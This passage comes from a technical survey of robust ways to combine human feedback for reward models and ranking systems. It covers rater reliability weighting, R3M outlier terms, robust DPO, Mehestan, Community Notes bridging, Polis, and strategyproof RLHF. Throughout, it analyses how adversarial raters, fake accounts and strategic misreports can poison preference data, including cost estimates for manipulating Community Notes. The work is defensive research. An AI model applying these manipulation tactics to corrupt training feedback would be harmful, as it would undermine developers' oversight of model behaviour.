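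Here too, reversing all the scores and all the trust values leaves every probability unchanged, so training can end with both reversed. The researchers therefore start with equal trust in every expert and a score of zero for everything. The first updates then work much like the pooled loss, which moves the scores towards the judgments of the larger group of experts. If the scores start at large random values, some behaviours score higher before any expert has judged them, and training tends to assign more trust to the experts who happen to agree with those scores.

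In 200 simulated runs with four experts, the starting point made a large difference to how often training recovered the right reward:

| Experts | Scores start at zero | Scores start at large random values |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 random | 100% | 18% |
| 3 reliable, 1 adversarial | 100% | 36% |
| 1 reliable, 3 adversarial | 0% | 62.5% |

The researchers then tried every mixture of ten experts. When training started from zero, it succeeded about 99% of the time if reliable experts outnumbered adversaries, and it failed if adversaries outnumbered them. Experts who answered at random hardly affected this threshold. The threshold was at equal numbers because the simulated adversaries made as many random mistakes as the reliable experts. Adversaries who made no random mistakes could presumably make training fail even when outnumbered, like the two hostile raters in the panel of five.

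The method also worked for training a simulated robot. With one adversary among four experts, the robot succeeded at a difficult manipulation task about 85% of the time. A method that filters out suspicious comparisons reached about half that rate, and a standard method that weights all feedback equally stayed near zero. A robot trained on the true reward succeeded 100% of the time. On a walking task with only 500 comparisons, replacing one of three random experts with an adversary raised the average score from 263 to 533, because an adversary who is consistently wrong still provides information, unlike an expert who answers at random. The same kind of swap helped in three of the four cases that Hosseini and colleagues could compare.

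They also ran a version closer to Dawid–Skene, in which each expert has some fixed probability of reporting the answer that the scores favour. It learned more slowly on the walking task and levelled off at about 850 points, compared with 950 for the trust values.

An attacker can avoid having their choices reversed by taking the adversary's side only some of the time, at random. Experts who did this ended up with trust near zero or slightly above it, so training ignored their choices instead of reversing them and learning from them. Each expert also has a single trust value for all subjects, so one who lies about only some subjects keeps most of their influence. All the experts in these tests were simulated.

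Hosseini and colleagues describe several other groups that now estimate rewards and reliability together. Shejole and colleagues (2026) alternate between scoring a fixed list of items and estimating each worker's competence. RE-PO (2026), a method for language models, similarly alternates between estimating each rater's reliability and estimating the chance that each label is correct, and uses both to weight the training. RGPO (2026) estimates the raters' underlying consensus and makes larger changes to the policy where reliable raters agree. Czempin and colleagues (2025) let a rater's expertise vary with the situation, which could help against selective errors, but their main setting assumes that no rater is hostile.

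### Judging labels instead of raters

These methods need a record of who gave each label. Published data sets often leave it out, and many product users rate too few answers for a developer to estimate each user's accuracy. In either case, the developer can instead judge each label by how badly it fits the reward model.

Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, do this with a method they call R3M. It gives each comparison $i$ its own outlier term $\delta_i$:

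$$P(y_w \text{ preferred to } y_l) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) + \delta_i\big)$$

A large $\delta_i$ means that something other than the quality of the answers explains the choice. If these terms were free, the model could explain away every label, so training adds a penalty of $\lambda|\delta_i|$ for each one. The penalty makes the terms sparse, which means that most of them stay at exactly zero. For given scores, the best value is

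$$\delta_i = \max\Big\{\log\big(\tfrac{1}{\lambda} - 1\big) - \big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big),\; 0\Big\}$$

In effect, the outlier term caps the slope of the loss at $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the slope for a label that contradicts the scores by 2 points is 0.2 instead of 0.88, and it stays at 0.2 even if the contradiction grows to 10 points. Labels that fit badly therefore keep some influence, and many together can still change the scores.

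Bukharin and colleagues prove that the learned rewards approach the true ones as the data grow, provided that the number of corrupted labels grows more slowly than the data. Apart from constant factors, the squared error is at most

$$\frac{s + m}{n}$$

where $s$ is the number of corrupted labels, $m$ the number of prompt-and-answer combinations and $n$ the number of comparisons. If the data grow from 10,000 comparisons to a million while the corrupted labels grow from 100 to 1,000, the corrupted share falls from 1% to 0.1% and the bound shrinks with it. If 5% of labels are always bad, the bound never falls below a fixed level. An attacker with a fixed number of accounts meets the condition as the product grows, but a workforce in which every twentieth label is careless doesn't.

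We learn little about the outlier terms from this guarantee, because the proof sets the penalty so high that every $\delta_i$ equals zero. The method is then the standard loss, apart from a limit on the size of the rewards. The bound also applies only to the average error over all compared pairs, so a false headline could get a badly wrong score without violating it if headlines made up only 1% of the data.

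In experiments with simulated robots, R3M beat the standard loss on average in 26 of 27 combinations of three tasks, three kinds of faulty labels and three levels of severity. The researchers also trained Llama 2 7B, a Meta language model from 2023, by DPO with and without outlier terms. Another language model compared each version's answers with those from before preference training. The version with outlier terms won 64.1% of comparisons on dialogue, against 59.9% for ordinary DPO, and 62.1% against 57.7% on summaries. The test had only 800 prompts per task, so chance could account for a good part of these gaps. Dropping doubtful comparisons and training again did about as well as outlier terms on summaries (62.6%) but worse on dialogue (55.1%), and took twice as much computation.

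In these runs, R3M marked 1.2% of the dialogue labels and 10.8% of the summary labels as outliers. These percentages are not reliable estimates of the error rates. The dialogue data probably contains more errors than the summary data, because Anthropic's crowdworkers, who supplied it, agreed with researchers less often than Stiennon and colleagues' labellers did on summaries. The number of outliers also depends on $\lambda$, which the developer chooses.

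Some noise-tolerant losses make no attempt to find the bad labels. Robust DPO, which Chowdhury and colleagues published in 2024, assumes that each label is reversed at random with a known probability $\varepsilon$. If $L_i$ is the usual loss for a comparison and $L_i'$ the loss with its label reversed, the corrected loss is

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L_i - \varepsilon\,L_i'}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

The corrected loss equals the loss on clean labels, on average over the random reversals. For example, if 10% of labels are reversed, a true 80:20 split appears in the data as 74:26, and the correction restores the 80:20 split. An attacker doesn't reverse labels at random, so the correction doesn't apply to poisoned feedback.

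A rater may also be reliable on easy questions and unreliable on hard ones. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* (2024) adjusts the Bradley–Terry model for how well a rater's choice is likely to match their true preferences, given their limited knowledge and judgement. In a test where raters were likely to misjudge answers, the resulting models gave more weight to factual accuracy than models trained with existing methods did.

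### Minority views that look like errors

The main objection to these methods is that they assume one shared standard and treat departures from it as mistakes. Suppose 16% of raters sincerely dislike health warnings, and nearly all the developer's questions are about such warnings. Dawid–Skene would give these raters an accuracy close to zero and a negative weight. Their votes for the answer without the warning would then count as votes for the answer with it, which is worse for them than being outvoted in an ordinary vote.

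Methods that correct for wrong labels also exaggerate the majority's share. If a developer assumes an error rate of 16%, the correction in Robust DPO turns a sincere 84:16 split of opinion into unanimity. With $\lambda = 0.2$, R3M would predict a majority share of about 96% from the same split, and 87% from a 60:40 split. The pooled loss would reproduce both splits exactly, at least before reinforcement learning sharpened them.

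Removing raters who seem unreliable can also shift the outcome in one direction. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that RLHF may not reflect genuine preferences. They studied PluriHarms, a data set in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. For each person, they compared how much the ratings varied within a theme, such as privacy or self-harm, with how much they varied in a random selection of that person's ratings. Removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

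The more consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings that were 13 points higher on average, so filtering made the ratings stricter as well as more consistent. In a related simulation in an appendix, which used panels of five raters, the verdict changed for 17 prompts when the whole panel came from the consistent half instead of the full pool, and for 11 when it came from the inconsistent half.

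Raters' inconsistency ranged gradually from low to high, so there was no separate group of bad raters to remove. Most raters were more consistent than expected from random grouping. Age, education, politics and other traits predicted almost none of the inconsistency. In the statistical model, differences between themes accounted for more than four times as much variation as differences between raters, so inconsistency seems to depend more on the theme than on the rater.

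The measure may also penalise careful raters. Two prompts about privacy can differ greatly in how harmful they are, yet a rater who gives one 10 and the other 90 will look inconsistent, while a rater who gives every privacy prompt 90 will look perfectly consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether such filtering improves a reward model.

A label that records only the winning answer can hide support for the others. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to judge responses to 107 locally relevant prompts. Each prompt had three responses, and three people marked each response as acceptable or not. For 85 prompts, or 79%, at least two responses had majority support. Responses in one of the three positions won for only 14 prompts but had majority support for 73. Chua and colleagues use the date of the country's independence to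 show why two answers can both be right. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, but Malaysia, which also included Sabah and Sarawak, was formed in 1963.

The 79% is weaker evidence of hidden agreement than it seems. Participants accepted 65% of all responses, and if they had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more responses with majority support. The figure does show that people often find several answers acceptable, which a choice between two answers can't record. The argument that the discarded answers reflect shared local or cultural views depends on the written reasons participants gave.

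### Separating minority views from mistakes

Asking raters the same question twice can separate careless raters from those who sincerely hold a minority view, which measuring agreement between raters can't do. A careless rater who makes random mistakes on 16% of items gives the same answer both times on only about 73% of items, while a rater with a settled minority view does so nearly every time.

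Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items in between so that raters don't remember their answers. They estimate that a useful measure of one person's consistency takes 15 to 20 repeats. A careless rater who gives the same answer again 73% of the time would have about a 0.2% chance of repeating their answer on all 20.

Some people fail such a test without being careless. In PRISM, another data set of ratings, one person saw the same friendly reply to "Hello" three times and gave it 10, 50 and 100 points. The researchers examined 44 cases in which a rater's two scores for identical content differed by at least 15 points. They interpreted 57% as involving no real opinion, as with the greeting, and 32% as cases in which the rater formed an opinion on the spot, weighing different considerations each time.

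A consistency test can't distinguish a sincere minority from an attacker, because an attacker who always votes for the dangerous answer also passes. A rater who consistently misunderstands the instructions passes too, for instance by taking "helpful" to mean "informative" when the developer meant something broader.

Another possibility is to model groups of raters separately, so that a minority gets its own reward model. Chhan and colleagues found that they could identify such groups from their rater weights. They simulated 15 raters judging a hopping robot. Of these, 11 wanted it to move forward and 4 wanted it to jump high. The weights of the two groups separated clearly after a short period of training, but the separation disappeared once the robot had learned to do both and the groups no longer disagreed about its movements. In a crowd of 150 raters, with 40 in the minority, software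 detected that there were two groups and identified the members of each. Weighted voting within each group then produced labels with an error rate of about 1% for the minority and zero for the majority.

This approach still needs every rater to judge every pair, and the groups have to disagree about the pairs they see. Many other methods don't need raters to judge the same pairs, but they require the developer to fix the number of groups or make other assumptions in advance. Modelling each rater separately takes many judgements from each person. Chhan and colleagues cite a method by Poddar and colleagues (2024) that used 7,500 comparisons per user, far more than most people would supply.

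Parisi and colleagues originally used the same weights to detect a cartel, a small group that tries to steer the result away from the truth. Chhan and colleagues redefined the term to cover any minority that consistently differs from the majority. The method detects both kinds of group in the same way, so a developer has to look at what the group is asking for before deciding whether to give it a model or remove its votes.

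A developer can also predict the whole distribution of judgements, for example that 70% of people would prefer B. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, trained language models to do this from two kinds of data with the same total number of labels. One set had ten labels for each of 5,000 prompts, and the models learned to state the observed share. The other had one label for each of 50,000 prompts, and the models learned by reinforcement learning with the reward

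$$1 - (q - y)^2$$

where $q$ is the stated share who prefer B, and $y$ is 1 if the single label favours B and 0 otherwise. Honest estimates maximise this reward on average. If 70% of people prefer B, stating 0.7 earns 0.79 on average, while stating 1 earns only 0.70.

The models trained on the larger set, which had only one rater per pair, did better. For a Google model with 9 billion parameters, the typical error was about 28 percentage points with single labels and 31 with ten labels per prompt. For an Alibaba model with 7 billion, it was about 30 and 34. Training methods also differed between the two sets, so the number of prompts may not explain the whole gap. Single labels lost their advantage on the Alibaba model when a logarithmic reward replaced the squared one. The labels came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Li and colleagues told to answer as various made-up people, so the test doesn't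 show how well the method would capture disagreement among real people.

Predicting the distribution of labels keeps a 16% minority's view in the prediction, whether or not that view is mistaken. It also keeps poisoned feedback, since an attacker who supplies 10% of the labels on a subject accounts for 10% of the predicted opinion. The developer still has to decide how the policy should use the prediction.

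## Limiting the influence of one rater or one organised group

Reliability estimates can miss raters who lie about only a few subjects. A developer can also limit how much any one person can change the result, without deciding who deserves trust. These limits apply to honest raters too, so the developer usually needs more ratings to reach the same result.

### Mean, trimmed mean and median

Suppose six people score an answer 5, 6, 7, 7, 8 and 9 on a scale with no upper end. Attackers then add scores of 1,000:

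| Scores | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six honest raters | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| With one attacker | 148.9 | 7.4 | 7 |
| With two attackers | 255.3 | 172.8 | 7.5 |
| With five attackers | 458.4 | 448.6 | 9 |

A trimmed mean that drops the highest and lowest scores and averages the rest withstands one attacker, but with two, a false score can remain in the average. Dropping $k$ scores at each end protects against $k$ attackers. The median stays within the range of the honest scores as long as most raters are honest, so its breakdown point is 50%. The mean has a breakdown point of zero because one attacker can move it anywhere.

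A bounded scale solves part of the problem by limiting how far one rating can move the mean. If six ratings on a scale from 0 to 10 average 7 and a seventh rater gives a 10, the mean rises only to about 7.4. Changing one of $n$ ratings moves the mean by at most $10/n$.

Raters have less to gain by exaggerating when their scores are combined with a median instead of a mean, but the median wastes information. If honest scores follow a bell curve, a median needs about 57% more ratings than a mean for the same precision. It also hides strong minority views. Suppose six raters score an answer 8 and five score it 0 because they have spotted a dangerous drug interaction. The mean is 4.4, but the median is 8, the same as if those five had scored it 7.

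### What the logistic loss limits

Raters of language models usually compare answers instead of scoring them. The slope of the standard loss never exceeds 1, so a single comparison can't distort the result the way a score of 1,000 could. However, the loss doesn't limit the total influence of a person who submits many comparisons. Suppose 1,000 raters each compare A with B once and 900 prefer A, which puts A 2.2 points ahead. If one more account then submits 5,000 comparisons in favour of B, B leads by 1.7 points, even though 900 of the 1,001 raters prefer A.

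If the developer counts at most ten comparisons per account, A stays 2.1 points ahead. This cap works only because 900 other people have judged the same pair. If the attacker is the only person who has judged it, the loss keeps falling as the reward model scores the attacker's preferred response further above the other, so even one comparison can produce an arbitrarily large gap. In practice, the reward model's other training data and stopping training early restrain the gap, but neither guarantees a limit.

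### Items that few people have rated

The median has the same weakness, since the median of one score is that score. Items commonly get few ratings when people choose what to rate. *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) describes a Twitter programme in which users wrote fact-checking notes on posts and rated one another's notes. Half of the notes had four ratings or fewer, so five accounts could have controlled the median score of any of those notes.

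Many guarantees assume that bad raters are a small share of the total. *Byzantine Preferential Voting* (Melnyk, Wang and Wattenhofer, 2018) describes a procedure for agreeing on a ranking that keeps every preference shared by all honest voters, provided that fewer than a third of voters are malicious. But even if attackers make up only 1% of all raters, they can be the only ones who rate an obscure item.

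Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Sparse Voting*, therefore limit the effect of each voter instead of assuming a share. They call a rule $L$-Lipschitz resilient if discarding any one voter's scores changes the result for any item by at most $L$:

$$|\text{Vote}_a(\text{all voters}) - \text{Vote}_a(\text{all voters except } n)| \le L \quad \text{for every item } a \text{ and voter } n$$

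So $F$ malicious voters can't move any score by more than $FL$, no matter what the other voters report or how few of them there are.

Neither the mean nor the median meets this condition, even in a large crowd. If a million voters score an item, half giving it 0 and half giving it 10, one more voter can set the median to either value.

### A median with a pull towards zero

Allouah and colleagues meet the condition by adding one term to the median. Their regularised median is the value of $z$ that minimises

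$$\frac{z^2}{2L} + \sum_n |z - \theta_n|$$

where $\theta_n$ is the score from voter $n$. Each voter pulls $z$ towards their own score with a force of 1, no matter how distant that score is. The first term pulls $z$ back towards zero with a force of $z/L$.

An item that nobody has rated scores 0. If one attacker reports a million, $z$ rises until the two forces balance at $z/L = 1$, so the score is $L$. With $F$ such attackers, the score is $FL$. Each honest voter who scores the item 0 cancels one attacker, so ten attackers against seven honest voters can raise the score only to $3L$.

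In the general case, removing one voter changes the slope of the whole expression by at most 1. The first term makes that slope rise by at least $1/L$ for each unit increase in $z$, so the lowest point can't move by more than $L$.

Honest voters face the same limit. If $L$ is 0.1 and everybody thinks an item deserves a 7, twenty voters raise its score only to 2, and it takes 70 to reach 7. The rule therefore suits cases where a score of zero is a harmless default, such as when it means a video isn't recommended. A larger $L$ lets the score rise with fewer voters, but it also lets each attacker change the score more. With no limit, the rule becomes the ordinary median.

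The argument also holds for the logistic loss, because it needs only the quadratic term and a slope of at most 1 per rater. Suppose the scores of two answers differ by $d$, and the developer adds $d^2/(2L)$ to the loss. With $L = 1$, a single comparison that nobody contradicts produces a gap of 0.40, whereas without the added term the gap would grow without limit. A thousand comparisons from one account still push the gap to 5.2, which implies that 99.5% of raters would make the same choice, so the developer also needs a cap per account. The guarantee doesn't apply to a neural reward model, because its scores all depend on shared weights.

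### A mean that limits outliers

A regularised median still ignores how strongly most people feel. Allouah and colleagues also wanted a rule that gives the ordinary mean once enough people have rated an item. Their clipped mean works in three steps:

1. Find a centre with the regularised median, using $L/4$ in place of $L$.
2. Replace any score more than $nL/4$ from the centre with the nearest value inside that range, where $n$ is the number of voters who scored the item.
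3. Average the resulting scores.

The allowed range widens as more people vote, so it eventually contains every honest score. If all scores lie between $-\Delta$ and $\Delta$, the result equals the ordinary mean once the number of voters $n$ is at least $8\Delta/L$. For scores between −10 and 10 and $L = 0.1$, 800 voters are enough. The rule can be applied without knowing $\Delta$ in advance.

A lone voter's score of a million is clipped to $L/2$, because the centre is $L/4$ and the range extends only $L/4$ beyond it. If an attacker reports the same score alongside 800 honest voters whose scores average 0, and the centre is also 0, clipping reduces the attacker's score to about 20, which moves the average by 0.025. The ordinary mean would rise by more than 1,200. Clipping greatly reduces an extreme score but keeps its direction, whereas trimming removes the score entirely.

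### Mehestan

Raters also use scales differently, so one rater's 3 may mean the same as another's 40. This matters most when raters have scored different items. Mehestan, the full procedure by Allouah and colleagues, puts raters' scores on a common scale before combining them.

Suppose four answers have true qualities of 0, 2, 4 and 10. Half the raters, here called P, score only A, B and C, and use a narrow scale. The other half, Q, score only B, C and D, and use a wide one. Mehestan would treat them as follows if there were enough raters for its clipped means to equal ordinary means:

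| Step | P's scores for A, B, C | Q's scores for B, C, D |
|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 1, 2, 3 | 20, 40, 100 |
| Stretch each rater's scores to run from 0 to 1 | 0, 0.5, 1 | 0, 0.25, 1 |
| Multiply by 0.75 for P and 1.5 for Q | 0, 0.375, 0.75 | 0, 0.375, 1.5 |
| Subtract 0.1875 for P and add it for Q | −0.19, 0.19, 0.56 | 0.19, 0.56, 1.69 |

The multipliers come from answers that both groups scored. After the first adjustment, B and C are 0.5 apart in P's scores and 0.25 apart in Q's. P's scores would need a multiplier of 0.5 to match Q's and 1 to match those of other P raters, so P's multiplier is the average, 0.75. Q's scores would need a multiplier of 2 to match P's and 1 to match those of other Q raters, so Q's multiplier is 1.5. Mehestan then compares the average scores of the shared answers to find how far to shift each rater's scores.

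In the last row, the two groups agree on B and C, and the gaps between the four answers are in the correct ratio, 1:1:3. If the developer had stopped after the first adjustment and averaged, C would have ended up 63% of the way from the worst answer to the best, when its true position is 40%. Allouah and colleagues prove that adjusting each rater in isolation can't solve this problem in general.

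Mehestan uses the clipped mean to find the multipliers and shifts, so no single rater can distort another's scale by much. It then applies the regularised median to each item. Each step uses a limit of $L/7$, and together these limits keep one rater's total effect on any score within $L$.

The procedure also has a guarantee about honest voters, which Allouah and colleagues call sparse unanimity. If all voters share the same underlying preferences and differ only in their scales, Mehestan recovers those preferences once each item has more than

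$$\frac{8}{L}\left(\frac{\text{largest gap between two items}}{\text{smallest nonzero gap}}\right)^2$$

ratings. In the example above, the largest gap is 10 and the smallest is 2, so the number is $200/L$, or 2,000 ratings per answer at $L = 0.1$. This is a sufficient number for the worst case, and fewer may do. Halving each rater's influence doubles it.

The guarantee also requires every two voters to have scored at least two of the same items, with each voter giving those items different scores. A large product would rarely meet this condition, because most pairs of chatbot users have never rated the same answer. If a person has no comparable raters, Mehestan leaves their multiplier at 1.

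Allouah and colleagues tested Mehestan on made-up scores from 150 voters for 300 items. The honest voters shared one set of preferences but used different scales, and half of them skipped the best items while the other half skipped the worst. With enough ratings, Mehestan came close to the true scores, but a plain median did not. When ratings were scarcest, Mehestan did worse than a median of scores that ran from 0 to 1 for each voter, probably because too few voters had scored the same items.

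In the test with malicious voters, honest voters each scored about 8% of the items, while malicious voters scored all of them. A typical item had about a dozen honest ratings, so about a dozen attackers could submit as many ratings as all the honest voters combined. Mehestan with $L = 0.1$ was more resistant to the attack than the version without a limit, and it lost little accuracy when nobody was malicious. However, the attackers all submitted the same random scores, whereas real attackers would choose which items to target.

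Unanimity is also a weak requirement for a rule that has to handle disagreement. Allouah and colleagues conjecture that no Lipschitz-resilient rule can always recover a view that only a majority of sufficiently active voters share. Nobody has proved this. If it is true, putting a fixed limit on each rater's influence means the result will sometimes differ from what most raters want.

### Fake accounts

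A limit per rater is really a limit per account, so somebody with a hundred accounts can move a score by up to $100L$.

The protection then depends on the price of an account. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) puts it at about $3 a month for Community Notes (formerly Birdwatch), where each contributor must verify a phone number. At that price and $L = 0.1$, moving an unrated item by one point takes ten accounts and costs $30 a month. Lowering $L$ to 0.01 raises the cost to $300 a month, but a hundred honest people must then rate the item before it can gain a point. Stricter identity checks raise the attacker's cost without this drawback, though they keep out some honest contributors.

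Developers can also stop raters from choosing which items they rate. If 100 of 10,000 accounts are fake and the developer assigns raters at random, fake accounts supply about 1% of each item's ratings, whereas all 100 could rate the same item if raters chose their own items. Selvam and colleagues calculate that an attacker would need a hundred times as many accounts if each item's raters were drawn at random from 1% of the pool. Companies that employ annotators already assign items to them, so this defence adds little work. It is harder to apply to private conversations, where only the user sees the answer.

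### Agreement across viewpoints in Community Notes

A hundred accounts that always vote alike resemble one group with one opinion. Bridging rules exploit this by rewarding items that people like even though they usually disagree with one another. Community Notes uses such a rule to decide which notes the public sees. Its core model predicts the rating that user $u$ gives to note $n$ as

$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

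A rating is 1 for "helpful", 0.5 for "somewhat helpful" and 0 for "not helpful". The term $\mu$ is a general baseline, and $i_u$ is the user's leniency. The numbers $f_u$ and $f_n$ place the user and the note on a single scale of viewpoints, which the algorithm infers from the ratings. This scale usually corresponds to political left and right. The remaining term, $i_n$, is the note's helpfulness after allowing for viewpoint. A note generally needs an $i_n$ of at least 0.40 to appear.

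Suppose raters on the left have $f_u = -1$, those on the right have $f_u = 1$, and the baseline and leniency add up to 0.2. All 90 raters on the right find a note helpful, and all 10 on the left don't. If the user values are fixed, fitting the note means drawing a line through its ratings, from 0 on the left to 1 on the right. The line passes through 0.5 in the middle, so $i_n = 0.5 - 0.2 = 0.3$, and the note stays hidden despite 90% approval. A second note with 80% approval on each side has a flat line at 0.8, so $i_n = 0.6$ and the note appears. Adding a thousand supporters on the right wouldn't help the first note, because the line wouldn't move.

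This example leaves out a penalty on large values. In the original version, the penalty on $i_n$ was five times as strong as the one on the viewpoint terms, so the model used the viewpoint terms to fit ratings wherever possible. The penalty also keeps $i_n$ near zero for notes with few ratings.

Wojcik and colleagues, who worked at Twitter, compared the bridging model with a supermajority vote that required 84% approval. In a survey, people who saw notes chosen by the bridging model were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading post than people who saw no note. For notes chosen by supermajority, the figure was 22%. The team used this survey to select its algorithm, so the 41% figure may overstate the effect, and in a later survey the reduction was 26%. In an experiment on the site itself, users who saw notes were 25–34% less likely to like or repost the post, but the experiment didn't compare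 bridging with other voting rules.

### How bridging fails

The rule suppresses many good notes even when every rater is honest. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran X's published code on simulated ratings so they could compare its decisions with each note's true helpfulness. The algorithm missed 1.3% of the helpful notes when everybody rated every note, but over 40% in every condition they tried with more realistic data, where people rated under 1% of the notes on average. The two tests differed in other ways too, but scarce ratings probably explain much of the gap.

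They then added raters who marked down any note they thought helpful enough to appear. Once about 12% of raters did this consistently, only unhelpful notes appeared. The algorithm removes raters who often disagree with its provisional decisions, and this filter worked while bad raters were rare. Above about 12%, they shifted those decisions enough to pass the filter. The 12% figure comes from one simulated run per setting.

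A user's position on the viewpoint scale depends only on past ratings, so an attacker can also build rating histories that make several accounts look like opponents, then use them to support the same note. Selvam and colleagues tested the core model on historical data from X. Among notes with below-median scores, 7.0% to 10.7% would have crossed the publication threshold with fewer than ten added ratings, depending on how extreme the accounts' apparent viewpoints could be. They estimated that ten such ratings would cost about $30. They also found that a "not helpful" rating can occasionally raise a note's score, because it tilts the fitted line.

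These figures don't reflect all of the safeguards in Community Notes, which also looks for accounts that often rate together and requires helpful ratings from both sides of the scale. Four of the seven researchers work on Community Notes, and in response to their study, X began to recalculate scores using only ratings it had solicited from contributors. It holds back a note if the two scores differ too much. A note that appears wrongly also attracts new ratings, which may remove it.

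In *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) criticise the standard model for giving all raters equal influence once it has accounted for ideology, whether or not they judge quality well. Their variant is designed to make better use of scarce ratings and to resist manipulation.

### Agreement across groups in Polis

Polis, an online platform for public consultations, sorts people into separate groups instead of placing them on a scale. Participants vote on short comments that others have written, and the software clusters people who vote alike. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* gives the score of a comment as a product over the groups:

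$$\prod_g \frac{A_g + 1}{R_g + 2}$$

where $R_g$ is the number of votes from group $g$ and $A_g$ the number that agree. The added 1 and 2 give a group that hasn't voted a value of one half. Ignoring them, a comment with 95% support in one group and 30% in another scores 0.29, while one with 70% in both scores 0.49. Researchers also call this measure group-aware consensus.

A group's size doesn't matter, so even a small group can block a comment. This protects minorities, but it also helps an attacker whose accounts form their own group. If 50 such accounts reject a comment, they multiply its score by 1/52, no matter how many other people support it.

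The score also depends heavily on how the software draws the groups. *The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) applied the formula to data from the French presidential election of 2007, in which voters could approve of several candidates. Of the leading candidates compared, François Bayrou, a centrist with supporters from across the spectrum, had the highest approval, at 47%. The formula ranked him eleventh out of twelve and ranked Arlette Laguiller, whose support was more concentrated, first.

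Missing votes worsen the problem. When Blair and colleagues hid most of the votes in a way that imitated how Polis chooses comments to show, the resulting rankings tended to be opposite to those from the full data. The Polis data sets they examined typically had 15.5% of votes present, which is within the range where the method became unreliable.

They propose to use many divisions instead of one. For each comment $y$, they split the voters into those who approve of $y$ and those who don't, and check whether comment $x$ has support on both sides. One version of the score is

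$$\frac{4}{m}\sum_y a_{x|y}\, a_{x|\bar y}\, w_y (1-w_y)$$

where $m$ is the number of comments, $a_{x|y}$ and $a_{x|\bar y}$ are the approval rates of $x$ among the two sides, and $w_y$ is the share of voters who approve of $y$. The factor $w_y(1-w_y)$ gives the most weight to comments that split voters evenly. This score ranked Bayrou first and stayed much more stable when votes were missing. Like the other bridging rules, it can't distinguish sincere disagreement from a voting record that somebody has manufactured.

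### From ranking content to training models

Developers routinely use the pooled logistic loss to train language models. The regularised median, the clipped mean and Mehestan have been tested much less, since Allouah and colleagues tried them only on synthetic scores. Community Notes ranks notes and Polis ranks comments, and none of the studies above used the scores from either system as a reward for a language model.

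Polis has influenced one language model indirectly. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, used Polis to ask roughly 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. They then trained a model on a set of principles with broad support. The participants helped choose these principles but didn't rate the model's answers.

A developer could combine raters' scores for each answer with a Lipschitz-resilient rule and use the result as the reward. Reinforcement learning would then enlarge whatever influence remained. If $F$ raters can move each score by $FL$, they can move the gap between two answers by $2FL$, and under the usual penalty $\beta$ the odds between those answers change by a factor of up to

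$$e^{2FL/\beta}$$

With $L = 0.01$ and $\beta = 0.1$, one rater can change the odds by a factor of at most 1.2, ten raters by 7.4 and fifty by about 22,000. This calculation assumes that training uses the combined scores directly and reaches its optimum. A reward model trained on those scores would also have to predict scores for answers that nobody has rated, and the guarantee doesn't limit how far one rater can shift those predictions.

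## Raters who misreport to steer the result

A limit on influence caps what a rater can gain by lying, but it doesn't remove the incentive to lie. Only a strategyproof rule, under which a rater never gains by lying, removes it. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) proved in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that existing methods aren't strategyproof and that any strategyproof method can perform very badly.

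### How a false dislike pays

Their simplest example has two raters and two features of an answer, which could be brevity and warnings. The first rater values only brevity, written (1, 0), and the second values only warnings, (0, 1). Answer $a$ has features (½, ½), and answer $b$ is shorter with no warning, (¾, 0). A rater's benefit from an answer is the sum of its features weighted by the rater's values, as in Ge and colleagues' linear rewards. The developer picks the answer with the highest total benefit.

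| Answer | Benefit to first rater | Benefit to second rater | True total | Total if the first rater reports (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | ½ | ½ | 1 | ½ |
| $b$ | ¾ | 0 | ¾ | ¾ |

When the raters report honestly, $a$ wins. If the first rater pretends to dislike warnings and reports (1, −1), $b$ wins. The first rater's benefit rises from ½ to ¾, and the second rater's falls from ½ to zero.

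The false −1 cancels the second rater's 1, so the developer sees combined values of (1, 0), as if the first rater were alone. If the second rater retaliated by reporting (−1, 1), the two reports would cancel out and the developer would learn nothing.

Raters choose between answers rather than submitting such numbers, so a strategic rater misreports by choosing as somebody with other values would. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an honest first rater picks $b$ over $a$ only 56% of the time, because the benefits differ by just ¼. The pretended dislike raises this to 68%. If the two raters supply equally many comparisons, $a$'s share of the choices falls from 53% to 47%, so training on the pooled loss also gives $b$ the higher score. If the first rater picked $b$ every time, $a$'s share would fall to 31%. That is also a misreport under the definition Kleine Buening and colleagues use, because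 it overstates a weak preference, even though the rater does prefer $b$.

Protecting the worst-off rater doesn't prevent this kind of misreporting. MaxMin-RLHF (Chakraborty et al., 2024) picks the policy under which the least satisfied group does best. If the second rater's values are (½, ½) instead, honest reports again select $a$, which gives both raters ½. But if the first rater reports (1, −1), $a$ appears to give them nothing, so the method switches to $b$ to protect them.

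Raters can gain from a similar lie under Borda count. In the example with five raters and three colours, red came first with seven wins to blue's six. If two of blue's three supporters falsely rank red last, red drops to five wins and blue comes first. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) therefore treats collecting comparisons as a design problem in which the developer has to choose incentives and sampling as well as the aggregation rule.

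### A feature that nobody cares about

A single strategic rater can do far more damage than this, as Kleine Buening and colleagues prove for a method by Zhong and colleagues (2024) that maximises total benefit. The example below uses their construction with numbers filled in.

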